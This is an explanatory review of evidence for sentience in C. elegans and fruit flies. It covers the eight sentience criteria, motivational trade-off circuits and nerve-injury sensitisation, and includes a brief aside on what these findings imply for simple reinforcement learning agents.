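# Sentience in Nematodes and Insects, and What It Implies for Small Artificial Agents

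## What it means to ask where sentience begins

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Scientists broadly agree that mammals and birds have it. Some still doubt that fishes do, and there is more doubt about animals without backbones. Much of the argument about the simplest cases concerns three small animals that researchers have studied closely. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons (nerve cells) in its usual hermaphrodite form. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has roughly 140,000 neurons in its brain, and a bee has about a million.

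In *The Edge of Sentience*, a book on beings whose capacity to feel is in doubt, the philosopher Birch (2024) defines sentience in two parts. A sentient being has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being, and at least some of those experiences feel good or bad to it. It does not need intelligence, self-awareness or the ability to reflect. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nervous systems produced a contentless white noise of experience. By this definition, an animal with only that noise would not be sentient unless the noise also felt pleasant or unpleasant.

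Some scientists use the word "sentient" much more loosely. In 2022 a team grew networks of about a million neurons from human stem cells and mouse embryos, wired them to a simulated game of Pong, and described them as sentient because they adapted to their input. Birch objects that almost any living cell would pass that test. Each network also had about as many neurons as a bee's brain, which is a reason not to read too much into neuron counts. The human cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is a stronger reason. It contains 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet there is no evidence that it helps generate conscious experience, and people born without one can have otherwise normal cognitive development.

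### Nociception and pain

Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before the burn hurts, so the pain cannot have caused the movement. Nerve endings in the skin called nociceptors detect the heat, and a reflex moves the arm.

Nociception is the detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, whether or not anything is felt, while pain is an unpleasant felt experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definitions doctors and researchers use worldwide, distinguishes the two. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. Its notes add that pain "cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons" and that an animal's inability to communicate does not show that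 it feels no pain.

An animal that jerks away from a hot needle has shown nociception. It may also be in pain, but the jerk doesn't show that it is, because in people the same movement happens too early for pain to cause it. Sentience also includes feelings other than pain. An animal might enjoy food or feel the discomfort of hunger without feeling pain, so even a firm finding that insects feel no pain would leave open whether they feel anything.

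### Markers and the eight criteria

Raja and colleagues report that, while the association was working on its definition, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues wrote to complain that the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain. It is usually easy to tell whether adult humans are in pain because they can say so, which no other animal can do.

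Anatomy provides much of the missing evidence for sentience in other mammals. They share with humans the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain most closely linked to experience in people. Birds have a differently built structure with similar patterns of connection. Insects and worms are harder to compare with us because their ancestors parted from ours more than 500 million years ago and their brains are organized differently. Octopuses can see even though their eyes differ greatly from those of mammals, so a different brain structure does not show that insects and worms lack feeling.

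Researchers therefore look for markers, observable features of behaviour or anatomy that they take to raise the probability of sentience. The list that has shaped most of the recent debate comes from Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, which the UK government commissioned when it was deciding whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team began with seven criteria from a 1991 working party and tightened them. One of the old criteria asked only whether an animal responded to harm in a way functionally similar to a human, and a withdrawal reflex might have satisfied it. In plain words, and with the learning criterion as the team later amended it, the eight criteria are these:

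1. The animal has nociceptors. Some nerve cells in a squid's fin, for example, fire only when something presses hard enough to damage the tissue.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses. Crabs and their relatives have paired structures called hemiellipsoid bodies, which in some species contain around half a million neurons.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions. After an injection of acid into an octopus's arm, the nerves between the arm and the brain stay highly active for a prolonged period.
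4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own chemical signals change its response to harm. Crayfish avoid lit areas after exposure to an electric field, and an anti-anxiety drug reverses this, as The Conversation's *Octopus, crabs and lobsters feel pain*, the team's own popular account, describes.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs, weighing a harm against a reward and changing its choice as either changes. A hermit crab will put up with a stronger electric shock before it abandons a better shell.
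6. It protects an injured part flexibly, in a way that suggests it registers where on the body the harm is. Octopuses scrape at their skin after the acid injection and stop when they receive a local anaesthetic.
7. It learns about harm in ways that go beyond the simplest association. People can do this: if a tone comes a second before each puff of air to the eye, they learn to blink at the right moment.
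8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured. Octopuses that received acid in one chamber and an anaesthetic in another came to prefer the second, even if they had liked the first one better to begin with.

Birch and colleagues treat none of these criteria as proof of sentience. Seeking out an anaesthetic is significant evidence by itself, but an animal that feels nothing could easily have nociceptors. The team states how confident it is that an animal meets each criterion, then counts the criteria met with high confidence. Seven or eight make the evidence "very strong", five or six "strong", and three or four "substantial". They offer this as a rule of thumb and decline to give the criteria numerical weights, which they think would be partly arbitrary.

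They also left out several things that can look like signs of pain, including reflexes and sensitisation. Sensitisation is a lasting increase in the response to a stimulus, and they excluded it because jellyfish and sea anemones show it without any central nervous system. In 2021 the team counted simple classical conditioning, in which an animal links two stimuli that overlap in time, but they later dropped it. Rats' spinal cords can still learn this way when disconnected from the brain, and people can learn this way from stimuli too faint or brief for them to notice.

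The team looked for behaviour that plausibly depends on a central system for weighing needs, risks and opportunities against each other. Birch grants that this approach is not neutral between theories of sentience. The criteria should matter to anyone who gives some credence to theories that tie sentience to this kind of central integration, but much less to someone who gives those theories none.

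### A threshold for precaution

Birch proposes two categories to guide farmers, laboratories and governments, because a count of markers does not determine what they should do. A sentience candidate is a system for which the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An investigation priority is a system that falls short of this standard, but that further research could plausibly raise to candidacy and that human activity affects in ways that might then call for precautions. Both definitions use the word "system" rather than "animal", so they can include machines.

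Calling an animal a sentience candidate does not mean that it feels anything, or even that it probably does. Birch sets the bar there because the serious theories of sentience disagree so widely. Some tie sentience to brain tissue found only in primates, and others to the mammalian neocortex. On the most inclusive theories, any brain mechanism that performs the functions of the vertebrate midbrain is enough, and insects may have one. Birch thinks the present evidence does not allow anyone making practical decisions to dismiss any of these theories. A neuroscientist who favours the primate theory could therefore agree that bees are sentience candidates while expecting that they feel nothing.

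The argument for acting at that point is that people who wrongly assume an animal feels nothing may do terrible things to it, while those who wrongly assume it feels will usually have wasted only some money and effort. So someone who slaughters crabs, even if convinced that they feel nothing, should still look at the evidence and consider stunning them before boiling them. Birch asks for proportionate precautions, which may amount to very little. If dust mites turned out to be sentience candidates, people might reasonably decide that there was nothing sensible to do for them.

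Candidacy requires positive evidence. Nobody can conclusively rule out sentience in a single cell, and if that were enough, everything would qualify. Calling a possibility "irresponsible to ignore" also involves a value judgement, which no experiment can settle. Birch accepts that different expert panels could reach different views from the same evidence about insects.

### Two meanings of "lower bound"

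Someone who asks where sentience begins may mean the simplest animal that is sentient, or the simplest animal for which there is good evidence of sentience. These could be very different animals. The second answer depends heavily on which animals researchers have chosen to study, and a single experiment can change it, whereas the first does not depend on research at all.

An animal can score low on criteria for sentience because few people have studied it. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), an update of the 2021 review, reports high confidence that nautiluses, shelled relatives of the octopus, meet just one of the eight criteria, against six for octopuses. But hardly anyone has tested nautiluses, and the reviewers were not confident that any of the cephalopods they assessed failed any criterion. So the scores do not show that sentience in this group begins somewhere above the nautilus.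 Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the criteria to insects and found no good evidence that any insect failed one, but large gaps in the research, especially on juveniles. For now, a low score for a larva mostly reflects how little larvae have been studied.

The legal boundary can move without any change in which animals are sentient. UK rules on animal experiments covered a single species of octopus from 1993 and all octopuses, squid and their relatives from 2012. *Six-legged suffering*, in The Biologist, points out that some insects now score higher on the eight criteria than some of the animals that UK law recognises as sentient, although that law excludes insects.

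It is also a mistake to infer that sentience extends as far down as the evidence for it. Even if there is good evidence that bees are sentient, they feel nothing if one of the primate theories is true, and everyone who relied on the markers has been misled. An author who places the lower bound at insects is usually making a claim about evidence, or about which animals deserve precautions, and is not committed to saying that bees certainly feel or that worms do not.

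### Calibration and the step to machines

No instrument detects feelings directly, so a list of markers cannot be checked against an independent measure. Researchers usually calibrate instead, using judgements about known animals to check judgements about an unfamiliar system. Birch and colleagues did this on a small scale with their own list of eight criteria. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, but jellyfish and sea anemones, on the evidence the team knew of, would not convincingly meet any. The list would have looked too strict if the rats had failed, or too easy if the sea anemones had passed.

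Few people dispute those cases, but *C. elegans* is contested. *The conscious nematode* recounts a 2020 argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, who assumed that the worm is not conscious. Since it has nociceptors, learns by association and makes motivational trade-offs, she concluded that those three markers are not good evidence of consciousness. *The conscious nematode* instead treats the worm's markers as "substantial evidence" that it is sentient. Both arguments assume that the worm has these markers, but Birch doubts that it meets any of the criteria beyond having nociceptors.

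Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, sets out three options for those who accept that premise: conclude that the worms are conscious, reject the particular markers, or stop using markers to find out which animals are conscious. Andrews takes the last option and argues that reliable tests, for animals or for AI, will have to wait for a secure theory of consciousness. This position is coherent, but it gives no guidance to anyone who has to decide how to treat an animal before there is such a theory. A more modest conclusion is that calibrated markers can be no more reliable than the judgements used to calibrate them, and judgements about worms are uncertain.

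Even so, Asimov Press' *What It's Like To Be A Worm* presents the worm's fully mapped nervous system as a test case that could help refine how people assess sentience in complex animals and in artificial neural networks. The machines most relevant to worms and insects are simple ones, such as reinforcement learning agents. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that tries actions, receives numerical rewards or penalties in return, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in the highest total over time.

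Such a program can learn to avoid a penalty, or to accept a small one to get a larger reward, which can look much like an animal putting up with harm to reach food. If that behaviour is evidence of sentience in a worm or a bee, it should also be evidence of sentience in a program that does the same. Alternatively, if the program plainly feels nothing, the behaviour is only weak evidence of sentience in the animal.

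## The nematode that crosses a harmful barrier for food

A worm that crawls through a harmful chemical to reach food seems to be making a motivational trade-off, the fifth of the eight criteria. Researchers can trace much of that choice from one named nerve cell to the next in *C. elegans*, which nobody can yet do for a crab or a bee. This makes the worm a good animal for studying whether a trade-off requires any feeling.

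### A nervous system small enough to map

In 1986, Sydney Brenner's team in Cambridge published a connectome of the worm, a wiring diagram of its whole nervous system. According to Asimov Press, the team cut a worm into several thousand ultrathin slices, scanned them with an electron microscope and traced the neurons by hand, using other worms to fill in damaged or unclear sections. Each neuron has a short name, such as ASH or AIB, and most come in left and right pairs.

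In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) treat a cluster of 180 neurons around the throat as the worm's brain. The whole animal has 85 sensory neurons, which detect chemicals, touch, temperature, light and sound, and 81 interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons. Motor neurons, which drive the muscles, make up about a third of the nervous system. Signals typically run from the sensory neurons through three layers of interneurons. The last layer contains the command interneurons. One pair of these, AVB, drives the worm forward, and another, AVA, drives it backward.

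The wiring diagram omits a lot. About 800 connections appear in every adult, but about as many vary from worm to worm. Neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no direct connection with, and hunger affects the worm's choices largely through such chemicals.

### Crossing a ring of sugar

*Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* (Irvine, 2020) describes a version of the trade-off experiment in which a strip of toxic copper ions lies between the worms and an attractive odour. Whether the worms cross depends on the concentrations of both the copper and the odour. *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans* (Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues, 2016) reports a version that instead used concentrated fructose, a sugar solution that can kill a worm by drawing water out of it.

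Researchers laid a ring of fructose one centimetre across on a plate without food and put two tiny drops of diacetyl outside it. Diacetyl is an odour that usually means food to *C. elegans*. They then placed ten worms in the middle and counted how many had left after 15 minutes. With 2 molar fructose, about 30% of worms left when there was no diacetyl and 80% when there was. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor showed no such increase. At 3 molar, almost no worms left even with diacetyl outside. Fifteen minutes without food did not change how often worms crossed, but they crossed more often after an hour and more often still after five hours.

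Ghosh and colleagues traced the effect of hunger to a pair of interneurons called RIM. In a well-fed worm, RIM releases a chemical messenger called tyramine, which makes ASH, the pair of sensory neurons that detects the barrier, more sensitive. RIM has no synapse (direct junction) onto ASH, so the connectome alone would not have revealed this link. Hunger suppresses the tyramine signal. Mutants that cannot make tyramine, or that lack one particular receptor for it, readily cross a 3 molar ring to reach the odour. Without the odour, they avoid the ring as much as normal worms do, so they can still detect it.

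A toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how hunger could reverse the worm's choice in this way. Let

drive = food odour − weight × barrier

and suppose that the worm goes forward when the drive is positive and reverses when it is negative. The weight stands for the sensitivity of ASH to the barrier. Set the odour at 2 and the barrier at 3. A fed worm, with a weight of 1, has a drive of 2 − 3 = −1 and reverses. A hungry worm, with a weight of 0.5, has a drive of 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 and crosses. The choice flips when the weight falls below two thirds, which is the odour divided by the barrier. If the barrier rises to 5, even the hungry worm turns back, because 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

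In the experiment, some worms crossed and others stayed under the same conditions, so the formula describes a tendency at best. Simply adding the signals may also be wrong. In a conference abstract archived by WormBase, an online database of nematode research, a team modelling the barrier choice rejected a simple sum in RIM. Their simulations fitted better if RIM worked rather like a coincidence detector, which responds when signals arrive together. But a coincidence detector is still a simple device, so a worm could still make this choice without representing food, injury or itself.

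### The octanol circuit, neuron by neuron

Worms also back away from the odour of octanol, an alcohol. Chao, Komatsu and colleagues showed in *Feeding status and serotonin rapidly and reversibly modulate a Caenorhabditis elegans chemosensory circuit* (2004) that food and the chemical messenger serotonin both alter this response. A worm on food stops quickly when it meets dilute octanol, backs up a little, then moves forward again to continue feeding. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, then makes a long reversal and heads off in a new direction.

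Zalucki and colleagues call this a classic motivational trade-off, in which the hungry worm tolerates octanol for longer in the hope of finding food. It seems a weaker example than the sugar ring because the worm only delays its retreat and doesn't cross a barrier. But it has the advantage that other researchers had already tested many of the neurons involved. They destroyed or silenced a neuron to see whether the behaviour needed it, or stimulated it to see whether its activity was enough to produce the behaviour. They often stimulated neurons using optogenetics, which relies on genetic engineering to make neurons respond to light.

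The circuit starts with ASH, which detects octanol as well as the sugar barrier. Worms without ASH ignore dilute octanol whether they are fed or hungry. When researchers switch ASH on with light, fed and hungry worms back away the same way, so hunger must also act through something else.

One contributor is AWC, a second pair of sensory neurons, which is active when there is no food odour. Its activity lengthens reversals, though it does not start them, and makes the worm less likely to go forward afterwards. Food odour makes AWC less active, so a worm on food starts its reversal sooner, keeps it short and returns to feeding.

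ASH and AWC both send signals to AIB, an interneuron pair in the first layer. The results for AIB are hard to reconcile. Hungry worms without AIB stop as quickly as fed worms, but when researchers engineered AIB to be less active, fed worms stopped slowly, as hungry worms do. Stimulating AIB with light produces reversals. Zalucki and colleagues conclude that AIB is necessary and sufficient for adjusting the timing of the response. That may be right, but AIB cannot simply be speeding up the response or simply slowing it down.

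AIB connects to RIM in the second layer and to AVA, the pair of command neurons for backward movement. Stimulating either RIM or AVA makes a worm reverse, and silencing AVA abolishes reversals. A worm without RIM can still make long reversals, presumably because AIB also connects directly to AVA. Silencing RIM linked the activity of AIB and AVA more tightly and made the response more like a reflex. RIM therefore seems to loosen this link, which lets the worm's circumstances affect its behavior more.

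Chemical messengers adjust these responses to the worm's state. Bacteria, the worm's food, stimulate a pair of neurons in the throat to release serotonin, which acts on ASH. When researchers give serotonin to worms that are away from food, the worms respond to octanol as feeding worms do. When researchers remove serotonin from those throat neurons alone, feeding worms respond as hungry worms do. Tyramine from RIM and a closely related substance from other interneurons counteract serotonin's effect on ASH. Tyramine therefore weakens the response to octanol, although it strengthens the response to a fructose barrier.

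Recent findings complicate the chemistry further. Zalucki and colleagues list dopamine among the messengers that speed up a feeding worm's response to octanol. But according to the review *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2025), added dopamine makes worms respond less to octanol, and mutants deficient in dopamine are oversensitive to it. *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli* (2025) reports that hungry worms, which normally avoid a repellent pheromone, stop avoiding it when it is mixed with an extract of their food. The effect depends on the strength of the extract and requires serotonin. Here serotonin helps the worm ignore a repellent, whereas with octanol it speeds up the retreat. So none of these messengers signals the same state, such as hunger or danger, wherever it acts.

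Zalucki and colleagues describe the circuit of ASH, AWC, AIB, RIM and AVA as necessary and sufficient for the octanol trade-off, which goes a little beyond the evidence. They acknowledge that nobody had selectively tested the octanol response after silencing or stimulating RIM and AVA, so they rely on experiments about reversals in general. Stimulating AVA makes a worm crawl backwards, which is only one part of choosing between food and octanol. The circuit is a good reconstruction from many separate studies, but no single experiment has shown that these neurons alone produce the whole trade-off.

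### Does a simple circuit show that the worm feels nothing?

Zalucki and colleagues first supposed that the worm is sentient and that feelings drive its trade-offs. They reasoned that the neurons that produce the trade-offs should then also produce the feelings. They compared the circuit these neurons form with parts of the mammalian nervous system that seem to work without producing any experience.

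Their closest comparison is with the stretch reflex in the spinal cord. When a muscle stretches, sensory fibres signal to two successive pools of interneurons, which signal to motor neurons. Some fibres skip the first pool, much as ASH connects to all three layers of interneurons in the worm. The spinal cord does not appear to feel anything by itself. People with paralysed limbs can have sensations of body position when electrodes stimulate the cortex, without input from the cord.

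Zalucki and colleagues make similar comparisons with vision. Electrical stimulation of the optic nerve produces visual sensations, so seeing does not require the retina. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process vision, causes blindness, but stimulating later visual areas can still make people see flashes of light. They conclude that neither the retina nor the primary visual cortex is necessary or sufficient for visual experience. Because the worm's circuit, like both of these, consists of layers of interconnected neurons, they infer that it is unlikely to produce experience either, and that motivational trade-offs are not sufficient evidence of experience.

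The conclusion about trade-offs is the stronger part. If a worm that feels nothing would be just as likely to delay its retreat from octanol as a worm that feels, then the delay is no evidence that the worm feels. Anyone who treats the delay as evidence of sentience has to explain why an unfeeling circuit of this kind would be less likely to produce it.

It is much harder to conclude that the whole animal feels nothing. Someone who mapped the human stretch reflex would also find a simple circuit, but couldn't learn from it whether the person could feel pain. The octanol circuit consists of five pairs of neurons, out of 302 neurons in the whole worm. Zalucki and colleagues call it highly improbable that "a small, isolated circuit in worms is conscious". They may be right, but the circuit in a living worm isn't isolated. *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity* (2023)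 notes that when worms are hungry, insulin-like signals from the intestine make them more willing to cross a barrier. *Disexcitation in the ASH/RIM/ADL negative feedback circuit fine-tunes hyperosmotic sensation and avoidance* (2023) describes another loop, in which RIM affects ASH through another pair of sensory neurons. If the worm has any experience, it could depend on activity across much of this larger system.

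The comparison with mammals is also very broad. Layers of interneurons between an input and an output are found throughout the nervous system, and the cortical areas that Zalucki and colleagues think do produce visual experience have layers and feedback too. We therefore can't use a likeness this general to tell circuits that produce experience from circuits that don't. The worm also has more forward connections than feedback ones, the reverse of the mammalian visual pathway. Someone who thinks that experience depends on feedback could treat this as evidence against experience in the worm, but that argument needs a theory of consciousness, which the likeness to the retina does not supply.

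Zalucki and colleagues ask more generally what is left for feeling to explain once a circuit fully explains a behaviour. Their example is hungry mice, in which one group of neurons in the hypothalamus is both necessary and sufficient to make the animal search for food and eat. But if a complete account of the neurons ruled out feeling, a complete map of the human brain would show that people feel nothing. Zalucki and colleagues don't accept that, and say they don't mean to deny that experience has a function. Their argument is better read as a warning against inferring feelings from behaviour without looking at the mechanism.

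### Irvine's unfeeling control

Irvine assumes that the worm is not conscious and uses it to test a list of 14 signs of pain that Lynne Sneddon and colleagues published in 2014. If the worm shows a sign, she doubts that the sign, in its current form, can establish that another animal can feel pain.

This depends on a distinction between measuring an animal's pain and showing that it can feel pain at all. Researchers judge how much pain a rat is in from its narrowed eyes and the position of its ears and whiskers. This works well if rats feel pain, because the facial changes rise and fall with nociception, which in rats usually goes with pain. But the changes are reflex-like, so a grimace would be poor evidence for someone who doubted that rats feel pain. Irvine thinks researchers have applied some signs of pain in mammals to fishes and crustaceans without noticing this distinction.

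The worm shows a surprising number of the signs. It has stress responses to heat and toxic metals. It can learn to avoid an odour paired with acid and remember this for up to 24 hours, in a life of two or three weeks. It crosses copper to reach an attractive odour. It avoids harmful heat less when given morphine. It also produces its own opioids, which dampen nociception when food and a harmful stimulus are present together, so it can keep feeding.

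Irvine gives a good reason to be cautious about treating the opioid results as evidence of pain relief. As far as she can tell, animals with nociceptors always have some internal means of turning the signal down, because fleeing isn't always the best thing to do. A drug that acts on this system should change the animal's behaviour whether or not the animal feels anything. Morphine's effect on a worm therefore shows only that the worm regulates nociception.

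Irvine accepts only one sign without qualification, the avoidance of places where something harmful has happened. She marks most of the others as invalid, unclear or dependent on the details. Trade-offs are in the last group, and she thinks they count when an animal compares many kinds of information, as a hermit crab does when it examines a shell by sight and touch and remembers the result for up to 40 minutes. She finds some of the evidence for pain in hermit crabs convincing, and does not aim to show that crabs or fishes feel no pain.

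Irvine admits that her assumption "may simply be question begging", since *The conscious nematode* treats much the same results as evidence that worms are sentient. She defends it by pointing out that the worm has very few neurons and, arguably, little central processing. The second point is open to challenge, since Zalucki and colleagues describe the worm's interneurons as a bottleneck where information from different senses comes together.

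Some of her case doesn't depend on assuming that worms don't feel. Simple avoidance learning is a doubtful sign of pain because a rat's spinal cord can do it when disconnected from the brain, and the copper trade-off is weak evidence because a handful of neurons can explain it. The worm is a helpful illustration where she has an independent reason like these, but otherwise pointing out that worms do the same thing only shifts the argument to whether worms feel.

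Irvine prefers signs that involve spatial memory. She uses them to distinguish goldfish, which she thinks plausibly feel pain, from *C. elegans*, which she says lacks such memory. She draws on a theory by Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, who tie experience to an internal model of the animal in space and deny that worms have one. But in 2021, Eleni Gourgou and colleagues trained worms in T-shaped mazes. Zalucki and colleagues report that the worms learned which way to go for food from touch and from the position of their own bodies, and still went that way after the food cues were gone. Zalucki's group takes this to mean that worms use sensory maps, and that they therefore should count as having experiences by Barron and Klein's standard.

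That seems premature, since a worm could learn to turn one way at a junction without any map of the maze. But the result still raises a problem for Irvine's method. If worms do have spatial memory, anyone who assumes they feel nothing must stop counting spatial memory as a sign of feeling too. With enough discoveries about worms, the same assumption could rule out every sign.

### A response that outlasts the shock

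The worm can also keep responding after a stimulus ends, which the calculation with the barrier would not suggest. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) put worms on a patch of food and applied an alternating current of 30 volts. The worms sped up from about 0.1 millimetres per second to two or three times that. After a five-second shock, they stayed fast for about a minute and a half.

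They also did not slow down when they reached food, although worms normally do. The effects lasted longer after a 75-volt electric stimulus than after a 30-volt one. Mutants that could not properly make certain neuropeptides, which are small protein-like messengers, ran for much longer, so these messengers normally help to end the response. Some researchers hold that emotions typically persist, grow with the stimulus, are positive or negative, and spread to other situations. Tee and colleagues compared the results with these four features and suggested that the worm's response may reflect a form of emotion "akin to fear".

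The lasting state seems real, but the evidence that it is fear is weak. The main evidence that the state is negative is that the worms ignored food, which would also happen if the shock triggered a strong signal to run that overrode the usual signal to slow down. The response also doesn't increase smoothly with the stimulus. At 75 volts, most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up afterwards, and a minute at that voltage produced no increase in speed.

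*Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for the experiment and describes the effect as reliable. The paper comes from the same laboratory, so it is not an independent check. It also presents the response more cautiously, as a way to study the neural activity that keeps a behaviour going. Such an experiment could identify which neurons sustain the running, but it would not by itself show that the worm is afraid.

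### Seven ways to make a trade-off

Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, think the worm gives researchers reason to refine the marker rather than drop it. They first set aside behaviour that only looks like weighing options. For example, a parasitoid wasp, which lays its eggs in other insects, has to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. Some species follow an inborn rule in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts they have met. Evolution has already balanced the costs and benefits, so the wasp need not represent them. In a motivational trade-off, the animal itself balances competing motivations when it decides.

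The idea that this requires feeling comes largely from the physiologist Michel Cabanac. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer or the drink was sweeter, and the two effects combined regularly enough to predict how much they would drink in new combinations. Cabanac proposed that pleasure and displeasure act as a common currency that lets an animal compare cold with sweetness. Brown and Birch discuss three objections to using such behaviour as evidence of sentience.

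First, nobody has established that trade-offs are linked to experience. Trade-offs show that an animal does more than follow fixed reflexes, as insects were once thought to do. But brains do plenty of central processing without experience, including early visual processing and posture control. Brown and Birch don't know of anyone who has tested whether people can make trade-offs just as well unconsciously. They think the test would be hard to run because there is no reliable way to separate conscious from unconscious feelings. It is also unknown whether the species that make trade-offs tend to have the other markers.

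The second objection is that *C. elegans* passes the test. Brown and Birch think it would be wrong to abandon a test for this reason alone, since nobody can rule out that the worm is sentient. Their objection is based on how the worm makes its choice. In some cases the choice needs only three neurons, two sensory neurons and the interneuron they connect to. The odour of diacetyl attracts the worm directly, and there is no sign that the worm represents the food the odour usually indicates. Only two pairs of sensory neurons attract the worm towards airborne odours, so one odour can interfere with the detection of another and make the worm's preferences inconsistent. Brown and Birch add that all animals are inconsistent in this way in some situations.

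The third objection is that pain may make trade-offs harder. Simon Brown argued in an earlier commentary that pain captures attention and crowds out competing needs. Experiments partly support this. People in pain are worse at telling high tones from low ones, and they give too much weight to stopping the pain at once. Brown and Birch reply that feelings may also be able to settle a choice without careful deliberation. Pain could push an animal towards one option, more strongly as the pain gets worse. They list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off.

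| Mechanism | How it produces the trade-off | Does feeling play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers good and bad experiences, along with other information, in an explicit decision. | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | The animal feels, imagines or remembers several good or bad experiences at once, and their relative strength determines what it does. | Yes |
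| Attention capture | Several states compete before any of them is conscious. The animal feels only the winner, which drives action immediately. | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Past good and bad experiences have trained the choice. The animal need not feel anything at the time it chooses. | Yes, during learning |
| Unconscious capture | Unconscious states compete and suppress one another, as hunger reduces the worm's sensitivity to a harmful barrier. | No |
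| Unconsciously learned habits | An unconscious reward signal has trained the choice. | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution has shaped an inborn, inflexible response that balances costs and benefits, as in the wasp. | No |

The table shows that the behaviour alone establishes little, and it also shows a limit to Brown and Birch's own approach. The two kinds of learned habit differ only in whether the reward signal in training was conscious. An animal could learn the same habit at the same speed either way, so watching it learn would not distinguish them. Attention capture and unconscious capture are nearly as hard to tell apart. Brown and Birch think experiments can help separate the mechanisms, but they admit this will be difficult.

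Brown and Birch suggest looking at how the amount of reward an animal requires to accept a harm changes with the situation. In an experiment with heated feeders, bumblebees chose where to land from memory, before they felt the heat. If present pain holds attention more strongly than remembered pain, a bee should require more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to land on one. Brown and Birch don't treat this as a firm prediction, since people sometimes choose a greater pain now to avoid dreading a lesser one later. Another approach is to test whether a harmful stimulus makes an animal worse at an unrelated, demanding task.

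In their view, a trade-off is stronger evidence of sentience when it has some of these features:

- The animal connects good and bad to a representation of things in the world around it.
- It combines information from several senses, or from different times.
- The choice affects attention and memory, and they affect it in turn.
- A fast, central process takes over from slower or less central ones, and dominates more as the stimulus grows stronger.

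Brown and Birch judge that trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fishes, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and that those in nematodes have none. Their judgement about nematodes is too strong, because the worm does combine information across senses and over time, at least in a minimal sense. A worm at the fructose ring combines a smell with a signal of dehydration, and its response depends on how many hours it has gone without food. Ghosh and colleagues compare the signal from RIM to ASH with the control of attention in mammals, where later stages of processing adjust the senses to suit the animal's needs.

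Brown and Birch would answer that hunger only changes the settings of a simple mechanism, and that the worm does not represent hunger as part of its own condition. The evidence so far supports them on this. But their distinction between worms and bees then depends mostly on the first feature on their list, a representation of the world. Someone who thinks that a creature could feel bad without representing anything beyond its own body would see a smaller difference between the two. For everyone else, the most informative experiment would require a worm to choose between two paths by remembering a barrier and a reward, before it could sense either. The T-maze results suggest that such an experiment might be possible. If a worm succeeded, its choice would be much harder to explain as a weighted sum of smells.

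## The fruit fly that stays oversensitive after a nerve injury

A brief electric shock makes a worm run fast for about a minute and a half, but an injury can change a fruit fly's behavior for much longer. Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* that for at least three weeks after losing a leg, flies tried to escape from mild heat. News outlets took this to mean that insects suffer chronic pain. The team also traced the change to particular cells, which lets us ask how far the experiment supports the word "pain".

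### Jumping at 38 °C

The team cut off the right middle leg of week-old flies at the femur (the thigh) and tested them between 1 and 21 days later. For each test, they put ten flies in a clear chamber, 5.5 centimetres across and 3 millimetres high, on a temperature-controlled plate. The plate started at 25 °C and rose to 30, 35 and 38 °C, with two minutes at each step, then spent one minute at 42 °C. Someone who did not know which flies were injured counted the jumps on video. Most of the behavioural comparisons used nine batches of ten flies per group.

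Uninjured flies hardly jumped at 38 °C or below, but at 42 °C each fly jumped about three times a minute. A 42 °C surface can kill a fly within minutes. In an earlier study, *TrpA1 Regulates Thermal Nociception in Drosophila* (2011), flies withstood temperatures below 39 °C for ten minutes without collapsing. So 38 °C is just under the harmful range.

For the first two days after the injury, the flies responded to heat as uninjured flies do. By day five they were jumping at 38 °C. The effect peaked by day seven and lasted through day 21, the last day of testing. Injured flies walked at normal speed, so the injury had not simply made them more active.

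In medicine, allodynia is pain from a stimulus that does not normally hurt, such as the touch of a shirt on sunburnt skin. In flies, researchers can observe only the behavioural part, a response to a normally harmless stimulus. Hyperalgesia, a stronger response to something that already hurts, would have made the injured flies jump more at 42 °C, but they did not.

### Loss of inhibition in the nerve cord

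Sensory neurons from a fly's leg run to the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of the spinal cord. There they lie close to neurons that release GABA, a chemical messenger that makes other neurons less likely to fire. Khuong and colleagues propose that the injured sensory neurons release so much of another messenger, acetylcholine, that they overexcite the GABA neurons. A gene called *twist* then becomes active in the GABA neurons, followed by caspases, enzymes that cells use to destroy themselves. A week after the injury, about 40% of the GABA neurons in the nerve cord were gone. The loss was greatest in the region that receives nerves from the middle legs, where it affected both sides, and there was none in the brain.

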